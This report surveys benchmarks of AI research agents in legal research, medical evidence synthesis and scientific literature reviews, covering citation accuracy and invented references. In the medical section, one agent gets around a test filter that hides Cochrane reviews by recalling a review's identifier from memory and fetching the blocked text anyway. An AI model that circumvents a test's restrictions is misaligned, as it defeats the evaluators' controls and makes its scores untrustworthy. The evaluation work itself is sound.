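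Models that made more tool calls did not tend to do better. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and met every rubric, but failed because it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but missed one rubric. A lawyer would probably find the second answer more useful, although both get the same mark on the test.

The models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, for example by comparing states or working out which of two conflicting precedents applies. They got 20.4% of these questions fully right, compared with 29.9% of the others, and the difference remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of rubrics and sources. On questions about whether a rule is still good law, they got 28.7% fully right, which is close to the average. That is encouraging, because overruled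 cases often caused errors in the tools of 2024, but the result is based on only 66 questions.

Results also varied by area of law, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. Family law is mostly state law, and state court records are less complete than federal ones. This may explain part of the difference, but Drozdov and colleagues did not test it.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers. On a sample of 45, its overall verdicts matched the majority of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another (87.9%). Since lawyers disagree about roughly one answer in eight, a score near 100% isn't a realistic target.

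Newer models generally do better. On November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's leaderboard with 55.8%, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max each had 55.3%. The leaderboard appears to use 208 of the questions, so the lead would be a single answer. Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06 for the same score. Some newer models do worse than older ones, however. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 48.1%.

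### Case-law databases and open web search

Legal Research Bench gives every agent both web search and case-law search, so it can't show which one matters more. The thirteen models averaged about 27 web searches and 11 case-law searches per question, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran eight or nine of each. On the trailer question, Grok 4.3 earned 76% of the credit using only web search.

*LegalCiteTrust* has a more direct comparison. The benchmark consists of 72 Chinese research tasks, each with a main question and a list of subtopics. It measures coverage (whether the report discusses what the outline requires), support (whether it supplies laws and cases as evidence) and trust. For trust, it multiplies each citation's scores for existence, fidelity (a faithful description) and applicability to the claim, then averages the products over the report. The final score, which can range from 0 to 2, is

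final = (coverage + support) × trust

The researchers gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, more tools step by step:

| Search tools | Coverage | Support | Trust | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Laws | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Laws and cases | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Laws, cases and the web | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Searching for cases added the most evidence. Case citations across all 72 reports rose from 4 with no tools to 146, about two per report. But trust fell because the model had more chances to cite something wrongly. Even with a case database, its case citations scored only 0.80 out of 1 on whether the cited cases existed.

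Adding web search to the legal databases made this model's reports slightly worse. The model searched the databases as often as before, about four times per report, and added about two web searches. But it cited only 73 cases, half as many as before. It may have found convenient explanations on web pages and relied on them instead of the decisions. The researchers didn't test web search alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do without the databases.

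Among complete systems, Deli's deep research agent had the highest final score (0.982), barely ahead of GPT-5 without a search tool (0.978). GPT-5 covered the outline better and its citations were more trustworthy, but it supplied much less evidence. Qwen's deep research agent supplied the most evidence but had the lowest trust score of the seven systems. Farui, a Chinese legal product, had the highest trust score but covered only 40% of what the outlines required.

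Checking citations and then revising the report helped more than adding web search. Telling the model which of its citations didn't exist raised trust from 0.74 to 0.81. Also telling it which ones it had misdescribed or misapplied raised trust to 0.89. Support fell from 0.49 to 0.42 because the revised reports contained less evidence. This seems a good trade for most legal work, provided the model doesn't remove an authority the argument depends on.

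### Software that detects false citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent can check citations in someone else's brief. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of court decisions. The five kinds of error were a citation to a nonexistent case, a case name that doesn't match its reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a misrepresented decision.

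On the 390 excerpts used for testing, the results were:

| Checker | Recall (errors found) | Precision (warnings that were right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

As an agent, GPT-5 missed few errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code's warnings were more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors. In an ordinary brief, a larger share of warnings would probably be false alarms, because errors are rarer there than in a test with planted ones.

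The GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because of missing data. For many cases, page numbers are available only from Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 marked 25.0%. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere before deciding. A better agent can therefore partly make up for an incomplete database, but not when the only copy with page numbers is behind a subscription.

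GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating the same failed lookup. The excerpts had a median of only two citations, so a full brief would be much more demanding. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

The checker was still useful on real documents. It found more than ten citation mistakes in the original briefs, which lawyers had written before language models were in common use.

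### Invented citations in court

Legal researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The cases come from dozens of countries, and coverage of the United States is particularly good. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

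The 2,334 cases can't be turned into an error rate because the number of filings prepared with AI is unknown. Apart from a few judgment calls, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

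The total also does not measure the accuracy of deep research agents, because many of the errors may come from simpler tools. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that reportedly came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian article quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 cases in October, but that includes suspected cases.

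Charlotin's total grew quickly at first, from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in December. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the increase, because it should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is fairly weak because the database depends on courts noticing fake citations at the time, so one that a judge missed in 2023 would usually have left no decision to find.

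The number of cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23, a pace that would bring it to about 200. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The 1,390 cases from 2026 and the 690 from mid-December add up to about 250 fewer than the current total, so he has probably added many older cases since then.

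Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues were less hopeful, based on earlier data. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Their newest model dates from late 2025, so both could be right about the periods they studied. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a lower error rate wouldn't necessarily mean less checking.

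A drop in invented cases would also not mean that other legal errors had become as rare. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A citation lookup would not have caught these errors because the cases were real.

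## Accuracy in medicine

Agents do best on medical questions that a recent systematic review has already addressed. If they read the review, they usually report its conclusion correctly. They do much worse when they have to find and weigh the studies themselves.

Doctors and researchers use agents to answer clinical questions (such as whether a drug prevents strokes), write long documents (such as literature reviews or guidelines), and help with individual steps of a systematic review (such as screening abstracts or copying results into a table). An agent that is good at one of these tasks can still be bad at the others.

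### Ranked evidence and missed trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In an observational study, patients and their doctors choose the treatment, and the people who take a drug may be healthier to begin with. Observational studies once suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. In 2002, a large randomised trial of a common hormone combination found slightly more heart disease among the women who took it. An agent that counts sources without weighing their quality could side with the observational studies because there are more of them.

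Systematic reviews usually rank above single trials as medical evidence. Reviewers search for every study that meets criteria they set in advance, judge the quality of each one and, where possible, pool the results. Many then use the GRADE system to rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as small samples, biased methods or conflicting results.

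Pooling gives precise trials more weight. Suppose trial i found an effect xᵢ with a standard error sᵢ, which measures how far chance may have moved the result. The simplest method gives the trial a weight of wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and calculates

pooled effect = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The 95% confidence interval is the pooled effect ± 1.96 / √(w₁ + … + wₙ). If it includes zero, the trials have not clearly shown a difference.

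In an invented example, three small trials found that a drug lowers the share of patients who return to hospital by 4, 5 and 3 percentage points, each with a standard error of 2.5. A larger trial, with a standard error of 1.25, found no change.

| Trials in the review | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three small trials | −4.0 points | −6.8 to −1.2 |
| All four trials | −1.7 points | −3.6 to +0.1 |

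An agent that misses only the large trial has a recall of 75% and reports that the drug works. Recall counts every study equally, but the large trial has 57% of the total weight.

Human reviewers miss trials too. Bobrovitz (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested an automated workflow called otto-SR on reviews by Cochrane, a research network whose reviews many doctors treat as the gold standard. In the median review, otto-SR found two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. In the new analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of one lost significance.

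### Literature reviews by the agents of 2025

The early tests of medical writing used agents that are now several generations old. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) asked four tools for a review of oculomics, the study of signs in the eye that reveal disease elsewhere in the body. OpenAI's agent wrote the most convincing draft, and readers without expertise had trouble telling it from a human-written review.

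The experts found references to articles that don't exist, including some that the agent attributed to real researchers. The text also described prospective trials that never took place and wrongly stated that no AI device in the field had regulatory approval. Readers outside the field did not notice these errors.

The agent invented fewer references when Ong and colleagues put a list of relevant papers in the prompt. It sometimes paraphrased older reviews instead of consulting the original studies, and like the other tools, it couldn't read paywalled journals. One of the experts still thought a mid-tier journal would probably accept the draft.

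Keplinger and colleagues (2025) gave five agents a similar task in dermatology. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of the results, about 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable and about 70% were completely correct. More than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source. These errors can range from a slightly wrong number to a reversed finding, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the medical claims were wrong. For the agents from Google and Perplexity, 47% to 50% of the references had fake authors or titles.

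Published reviews are not a perfect standard either. In *Quality of systematic reviews and meta‐analyses in dermatology*, Muthiah, Lee and colleagues examined reviews from 2010 and 2019 in the ten highest-ranking dermatology journals and found that most had a high risk of bias and critically low methodological quality. These failings differ from the agents' invented references, but they mean that an agent's report could match a published review in quality and still be poor.

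Early tests of question answering were mixed as well. MedBrowseComp, a 2025 set of over 1,000 questions from physicians, requires an agent to combine facts from several medical sources. The leading agents answered about a quarter correctly, according to Wong and colleagues. On patients' questions about knee ligament surgery, OpenAI's agent gave more complete answers than DeepSeek R1 (4.0 against 3.2), but readers needed about 14 years of schooling to follow them, compared with nine for DeepSeek's. Readability is the easier problem to fix, because a user can ask for simpler language.

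### Clinical questions with a recent review

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, November 2026) tested how well agents report current medical evidence. Its 65 questions are based on 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models, small enough to run on one laptop, searched the medical databases PubMed and Europe PMC and read abstracts. Each model answered every question three times.

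A language model gave each answer up to 12 points. An answer earned three points for the direction of the effect, two for its size, two for a GRADE rating within one level of the review's, and one for wording that fits the rating. The other points were for harms, sources and the reason for a lower rating. An answer lost six points for citing a source the agent had not retrieved, and three for advising a specific patient.

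The models averaged between 84% and 90% of the available points. Their results depended heavily on whether they had read the current Cochrane review:

| Current review | Answers | Scored below 60% | Missed the direction of the effect | Missed its size | Missed the reported harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 639 | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Found but not read | 16 | 12.5% | 6% | 62% | 75% |
| Never found | 114 | 29.8% | 20% | 82% | 60% |

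Finding the review probably explains most of the gap. Questions whose reviews are hard to find may also be harder in other ways, but the gap was about as large when Gumus compared answers to the same question.

In one run, Qwen3.8 read a Cochrane review from 2020. The citation was real, but the review was out of date. The only sign of this was a line in its database record noting that newer reviews now address the question, and the agent didn't look for them. It reported low certainty, whereas the current review reports high certainty that the treatment makes no difference.

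Agents that had read the review overstated its findings in 18% of their answers. Under GRADE, moderate certainty calls for "probably" and low certainty for "may", but the overstated answers often named the right level of certainty and then gave the effect as a plain fact. A doctor who reads only the first sentence would miss the uncertainty. However, nearly half of the overstatements across the whole test were plain statements that a treatment makes little or no difference, and physicians may find some of these acceptable.

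Invented references, the main complaint of 2025, had almost disappeared. Among 886 answers, including those from a harder version of the test, ten cited an identifier that the agent had not retrieved. Eight of those identifiers were real ones with typing errors. Only one did not exist and did not resemble any identifier the agent had retrieved. The agents had been told to cite only records they had retrieved, an instruction that ordinary users may not think to give.

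Gumus, a computer engineer, drafted the grading criteria, and no physician had graded the answers by the time of publication. A second judge from another model family agreed with 94% of the first judge's decisions in the main test, but both models could have made the same mistakes. The test also didn't include the leading commercial models.

### Clinical questions without a review to copy

Many clinical questions have no recent Cochrane review. To simulate this, Gumus blocked the reviews for 40 of the questions and limited the search to records from before each review's search date. Average scores on those questions fell from 82–88% to 32–57%.

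Part of the drop came from agents that never answered. In 43 of 160 runs, they reached the 40-message limit, mostly because they kept searching instead of reading. When Gumus doubled the limit, two of the three retested models gained almost 30 points but still scored far lower than with the review. A perfect score may also be impossible this way, since a review's pooled estimate cannot always be rebuilt from abstracts.

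Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran a similar experiment with commercial agents. The team, led from Princeton University, turned Cochrane reviews into over 9,000 questions and tested agents on 268 recent ones. They split each answer into single facts and had a language model compare these with the review:

precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)

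Recall is the share of the review's concluding facts that the answer covers. Suppose an answer contains ten facts. The review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three, so the answer's precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the answer covers three of the review's five concluding facts, its recall is 0.60 and its F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.57.

| System | F1 with the review available | F1 with the review hidden |
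|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | – |
| o3 Deep Research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.469 | – |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | – |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | – |
| GPT-5.1 with search | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 0.411 |

(OpenEvidence is a search product for doctors.)

GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 with no tools, so searching with the review hidden made its answers slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less than 0.01 from the same kind of search. The individual studies evidently added little to what these models could already recall. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is several releases newer, did clearly better.

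However, the filter removed any web page that contained the word "Cochrane", which must include many legitimate papers that cite a Cochrane review. One agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also got around the filter by producing the identifier of a hidden review from memory and fetching the text through Europe PMC's API. The researchers then closed the gap.

A true statement lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it, and the judge had only the abstract and a plain-language summary of each review, so the low scores don't mean that most of what the agents wrote was false. Contradictions are more worrying. Jung and colleagues found that 50.8% of OpenEvidence's answers and 59% of Google AI Mode's contradicted the review at least once, although both tools could have found it.

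Even these percentages may be too high, because a single wrong verdict by the judge on any fact is enough to mark the whole answer as contradictory. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of facts, 46% of answers with 20 facts would contain at least one false alarm. The two doctors who labelled the validation set agreed on only 69% of the precision labels, about as often as the judge agreed with them.

The two studies also seem to disagree about the main cause of failure. Jung and colleagues examined 20 records of agents' work and found errors in combining evidence in 18, but errors in finding or choosing sources in only six. In Gumus's test, most failures came from not finding the review. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this. Gumus asked for a few main points and usually deducted only one point for overconfident wording, while Jung and colleagues checked every fact, and an agent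 can get the main finding right while misstating many other details.

### Writing a tumour guideline

*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well systems write a much longer kind of document. The team, mainly from Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave 17 systems the name of a tumour and a list of sections, and asked for a complete guideline. They compared the results with 50 entries from the World Health Organization's classification of tumours, which they had split into 5,133 claims.

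The overall score combines the quality of the document, as judged by GPT-4.1, with three checks on its claims and sources:

| System | Overall score | WHO claims covered | Search score | Claims whose source fits the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-v1.5-pro | 0.631 | 45.2% | 0.496 | 96.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 0.576 | 44.7% | 0.450 | 85.7% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 0.561 | 44.4% | 0.254 | 90.8% |
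| GPT-5.2 with search | 0.527 | 35.3% | 0.405 | 69.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.348 | 18.9% | 0.236 | 47.5% |

Liu and colleagues call the last column factual consistency, but the judge only decided whether the claim and the source concern the same or a closely related topic. A guideline that stated the opposite of a trial's result could still pass. The percentage also excludes claims without a web address to check.

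The search score is generous too. It is

0.6 × recall + 0.4 × quantity

where recall is the share of the WHO's references that the system found, and quantity is the number of references it gave relative to the WHO's, up to a maximum of 1. A system could get 0.4 by citing enough irrelevant papers. MiroThinker's score of 0.496 means that it found somewhere between 16% and 50% of the WHO's references.

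Coverage was worst for treatment. On average, the systems included 19.2% of the WHO's claims about treatment, 22.2% of those about telling similar tumours apart and 28.8% of those about disease mechanisms. No system reached 30% on treatment. These omissions are a serious gap in a document that is supposed to guide care. The figures don't show how often the systems gave false advice, because none of the three checks tests whether a claim is true.

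The WHO texts are also an odd model for a treatment guideline, since they are meant mainly for defining and diagnosing tumours. A system could recommend a correct treatment that the WHO entry doesn't mention and get no credit for it.

Three senior medical experts rated the quality of 40 of the documents. They ranked the documents much as GPT-4.1 did (a rank correlation of 0.75) but gave higher ratings, even to the weaker systems. The documents seem to have been generally plausible medically, which makes their omissions easy to overlook.

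### A comparison by medical experts

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge. In *DeepER-Med*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people compare the answers instead. Eleven biomedical experts contributed 100 questions, such as what the earliest imaging features of a certain retinal disease are. They graded answers from OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence, Google AI Mode and DeepER-Med without knowing which system had written which answer. The researchers had built DeepER-Med themselves at the US National Institutes of Health.

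| | DeepER-Med | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate answer | 77 | 69 |
| Relevant references | 81 | 59 |
| Good analysis | 67 | 47 |
| Chosen as best, alone or tied | 60 | 43 |

Chance could explain the difference in accuracy but not the difference in references. DeepER-Med takes its references directly from databases such as PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, so its model can't invent them. The experts found some fabricated citations in the other systems' answers. DeepER-Med's model can still misdescribe a real paper, as OpenAI's agent did in the dermatology test.

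This evidence is favourable, but it comes from a team that tested its own product and chose what to measure. The experts didn't know where each answer came from, which reduces the risk of bias. Only 24 of the questions were clinical, while 54 concerned basic biology and 22 the path from laboratory findings to treatment. The comparison is therefore mostly about biomedical research and offers limited guidance to a doctor choosing a treatment.

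The best of the other systems still gave highly accurate answers to 69 of 100 expert questions. The F1 scores in the test by Jung and colleagues look much worse, at about 0.5, but that test counted every fact, whereas the experts judged whole answers. An answer that experts consider good can omit half of a Cochrane review's conclusions.

### Steps of a systematic review

A systematic review has to include nearly every eligible study, so a tool with high precision but mediocre recall is of limited use. In a radiology test that Wong and colleagues describe, the agents from OpenAI and Google found mostly relevant papers but missed a fair number of other relevant ones.

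In the myopia test by Loke and colleagues, agents found studies that met the inclusion criteria and described them fairly accurately, but none could carry out a genuine meta-analysis. Their summary tables, which should contain the numbers needed for pooling, often omitted studies or included invented entries. A trial can't be entered in the formula above if its standard error is missing, and it can get far too much weight if the standard error is wrong.

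*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026), a survey of research on guidelines that experts update continually, concludes that language models can write a database search but can't yet search or screen reliably enough on their own. An older text-analysis tool had a precision of 88% but a recall of only 40%, so it is better suited to filtering results than to a full search.

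Bobrovitz reaches the opposite conclusion and describes otto-SR's performance as superhuman. In the Cochrane reviews, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies. The two views can be reconciled, at least partly, because otto-SR is a workflow designed for systematic reviews, while Loke and colleagues gave general agents a single broad assignment. Dividing the work into steps, with fixed criteria for each, appears to make a large difference to accuracy. However, the otto-SR result came from its developers, and the median could be zero even if a few reviews had many errors.

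There is demand for faster reviews. *Unmasking bias in the evidence ecosystem* (2026), which analyses 311,751 meta-analyses, argues that people working by hand can't keep up with the growth in publications. A somewhat imperfect automated update may be more useful than a careful review that is six years old, if someone checks the studies the update adds.

### Have newer models outgrown the early results?

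Wong and colleagues argue that deep research agents are an incremental step for medicine, continuous with older retrieval systems. They also point to unreliable citations, opaque ranking of sources and the risk that doctors will lose practice in judging studies themselves. They recommend using agents to help gather information, with a person checking the result.

Much of the four researchers' evidence comes from 2025 agents, and some comes from overlapping teams. Three of the four also worked on the oculomics test, and the myopia test shares an author with their article. The early evidence is therefore narrower than it appears from the number of papers, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

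There is strong evidence that newer models have outgrown these results on invented references, but the evidence is weaker for synthesis. Small open models now almost never invent a reference when they search a medical database, and Wong and colleagues accept that the latest models have largely solved blatant fabrication. On synthesis, with the review hidden, the best F1 rose from 0.337 for o3 Deep Research to 0.411 for GPT-6.1 Sol. This is real progress, but the newer model's syntheses still leave out or misstate a lot.

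These figures don't show whether newer agents misrepresent their sources less often than those in the dermatology test, because one is the share of answers with overconfident wording (18%) and the other is the share of statements with subtle errors (50%). Repeating the dermatology test with current agents would take few resources and would answer the question directly.

There is very little evidence on whether agents help patients. Wang and colleagues tested DeepER-Med on eight cases from a cancer centre's tumour board, a group of specialists that agrees on treatment for difficult cases. Clinicians judged its conclusions consistent with the board's in seven cases and its evidence fully reliable in five. With eight cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 47% to nearly 100%. The board had already made its recommendations, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would have improved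 them.

Many people already use these tools. Jung and colleagues cite company figures of 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health and more than 200 million consultations on OpenEvidence. Yet Wong and colleagues found few studies of deep research agents in real clinical work. Benchmark scores and eight past cases would not meet the standards that doctors apply to a new drug. A randomised trial could compare doctors who use an agent with doctors who use their normal sources, measuring the time they take, the errors they make and what happens to their patients.

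Until such trials exist, Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors check the statements most likely to affect treatment against the original papers or guidelines, and look for more than one independent source. Based on the Cochrane tests, a quick search for a newer review may also help, because an agent that has missed one can give an outdated answer with genuine references.

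## Accuracy in scientific literature reviews

Most agents now write literature reviews that cite real papers and describe them fairly accurately. But these reviews often leave out more than half of the papers an expert would include, and they contain little judgement about the papers they do include.

To write a good review, an agent has to find nearly all the relevant papers, work out which ones matter, report their findings correctly and say what is still unsettled. Medical systematic reviews use written criteria to choose which papers to include. In most other sciences the reviewer decides, so two good reviews of the same subject can cite rather different papers.

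### Forty real papers

Suppose an agent reviews the research on how bus fares affect car traffic and cites 40 papers, all of them real. An expert's published review of the same subject cites 150, including 30 of the agent's 40.

existence = 40/40 = 100%

precision = 30/40 = 75%

recall = 30/150 = 20%

A reader could open all 40 papers without noticing that 120 relevant ones are missing. The 20% recall is hard to interpret by itself, because even a perfect choice of 40 papers would reach only 27%. Most of the shortfall comes from the list being short. As with the drug trials in the earlier example, which papers are missing matters more than how many. If most of the agent's 30 relevant papers come from one research group whose results nobody else could reproduce, its conclusions are probably wrong.

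### Tests based on published reviews

For *ReportBench*, ByteDance researchers collected 678 peer-reviewed surveys and chose 100 of them. A language model read each survey and wrote a question, with a cutoff date for the literature, to which that survey would be the ideal answer. The researchers took the experts' reference list from each survey's source files and kept only the references cited in the text. Some agents found the original survey, so the researchers told agents not to cite it.

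The lists average 153 references. These are some of the results from July 2025:

| System | References per report | Share that is on the expert's list | Share of the expert's list found | Cited statements that match their source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 38.5% | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 72.9% |
| o3 with search tools | 12.3 | 29.9% | 3.1% | 31.4% |
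| Claude Sonnet 4 with search tools | 6.7 | 33.7% | 2.1% | 73.7% |

With ten references, OpenAI's agent could not have found much more than 6% of an average reference list. Google's agent could have found about 21% but found under 4%, so the length of its reports doesn't explain its low recall. Both agents' uncited factual statements were fairly accurate. Two Gemini models with web access voted on these statements and accepted 96% of those from OpenAI's agent and 92% of those from Google's.

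Agents also cited few papers in a similar test from June 2026. *Lacuna* (2026), which presents a research tool for machine learning, uses 25 surveys that cite roughly 140 papers each. The agents cited about 6 to 16 papers per report, so their recall could not have been above about 11%. Their low recall is therefore partly due to the short format they choose by default. A user who wants a full review should probably ask for a long list of papers before any prose.

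*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that calls for a short list of references. An agent receives the abstract of a new computer science paper and writes its "related work" section. In the 63 original papers, this section cites 23 references on average. The coverage score includes only important references, which an author could not easily omit or replace. OpenAI's agent found 18.7% of them, the best result of any existing system. The team's August 2025 leaderboard lists 22.8% for the same agent, so the exact figure depends on the version of the calculation.

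Finding the right papers solved only part of the problem. When Patel and colleagues gave their own system all the important references, its coverage of the key facts in the original section rose from 31% to only 53%.

Citations scored much lower here than in ReportBench. Only 39.9% of the citations from OpenAI's agent supported a claim in their sentence, compared with about 90% in the human-written sections, an estimate from a small sample checked by hand. The two tests gave the agent different tasks and search tools and checked its citations differently, so it's unclear which test's result is closer to what a user would see. Both tests predate the current models by more than a year.

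### Why an expert's list is an imperfect standard

Several papers on a subject often make the same point, and an author needs to cite only one or two. An agent that cites a different but equally good paper loses credit on recall, so the ByteDance researchers treat recall as a secondary measure.

DeepScholar-Bench provides some evidence that agents find relevant papers but often miss prominent ones. A language model rated the relevance of every reference, and those chosen by OpenAI's agent scored slightly higher (63%) than those in the original papers (59%). However, the median number of citations to the agent's sources was, on average, only about an eighth of the median for the original papers' references. Citation counts favour older and more fashionable work, but a gap this large suggests that the agent missed many papers that specialists would expect to see.

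Deciding which references are important only partly solves the problem, because models' judgements of importance also differ from people's. In a check with computer science PhD students, the model that sorted the references matched the students' majority view 66% of the time. It identified only about half of the references the students considered important.

Experts also make mistakes. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, seven language models extracted measurements from papers that a 2006 review had summarised. Almost all the models disagreed with the review on certain values, and the review was wrong. For instance, it had used an incorrect conversion factor and matched some magnesium concentrations to the wrong results.

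It is hard to say how far below human performance a recall of 20% is without knowing how much of an expert's list a second expert would find when reviewing the same subject independently.

### Lists without a matter of taste

The Spanish plume test by Al Kalbani and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties, because its list contains every peer-reviewed article that the original reviewers found with the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Besides the two coding agents described earlier, the test covered three products in their deep research modes. Of the 102 articles on the list, ChatGPT found 40, Gemini 16 and Claude 7. Gemini reported 35 matches but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

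A good review could leave out most of the 102 articles, since 84 mention the weather pattern only in passing. But the five tools tested, including the coding agents, each found only 4 to 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it at length. The researchers ran each tool only once and didn't control which websites it was logged in to, so the ranking of the tools is less reliable than the finding that all of them missed important work.

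The calcium study mentioned earlier, in which agents had to find 19 older articles about a heart-muscle protein, separates finding papers from reading them. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 in three ways:

| What GPT-5.5 received | Values and experimental conditions reported correctly |
|---|---|
| The articles and an expert's detailed instructions | 95.6% |
| The articles and instructions it had written itself | 90.3% |
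| Only the task of finding the articles and extracting the data | 37.1% |

(The first two rows cover eight articles, and the last covers the full list.)

The model scored about five points lower when it wrote its own instructions and more than 50 points lower when it had to find the articles. The values the agents did report were usually close to correct. Across the seven agents, 84% to 89% of the binding constants were within a factor of two of the expert's figure, although that is a generous margin for a measurement.

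How often references are invented now depends heavily on the tool. In the same study, Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 different references (45%), and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of its 69 (29%). The other five agents, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, invented none in five runs each. Only two of Qwen's 60 references were completely correct, because most of the real ones had the wrong authors, year or journal. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the searches they scored. However, a search by Google's NotebookLM, which they excluded because it used the answer list, reported a nonexistent article with the identifier of an unrelated paper.

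### Judgement and synthesis

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave three tools all 102 articles, so the tools didn't have to search for them. The tools had to record how each article used the term "Spanish plume" and provide a quotation. Codex and Claude Code copied every quotation correctly, while NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of 101.

All three agents identified the 18 articles that discuss the subject substantially. They also misclassified articles that only mention it in passing as substantial discussions, from 40% of them for Claude Code to 79% for Codex. A researcher who relied on Codex would think that 84 articles discuss the subject in depth. A model can easily make this mistake if it searches for the term without assessing how much the article depends on it.

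The tools also wrote a synthesis organised around ten themes. Two experts rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the original review, and reviewer B is a storm researcher who had no part in it.

| Tool | Articles cited | Accuracy (A) | Insight (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
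| NotebookLM | 41 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 27 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The reviewers disagreed about which tool was best and gave the same rating only 24% of the time, but both rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. Reviewer B described the texts as summaries without insights. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they required a source and page for every claim but no interpretation. A researcher who wants an argument should ask for one, although the result will need more checking.

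The tools were weakest at reporting what is unsettled. Their instructions were not to claim a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but NotebookLM used the phrase "absolute consensus", and reviewer A found all three tools overconfident about where the literature agrees.

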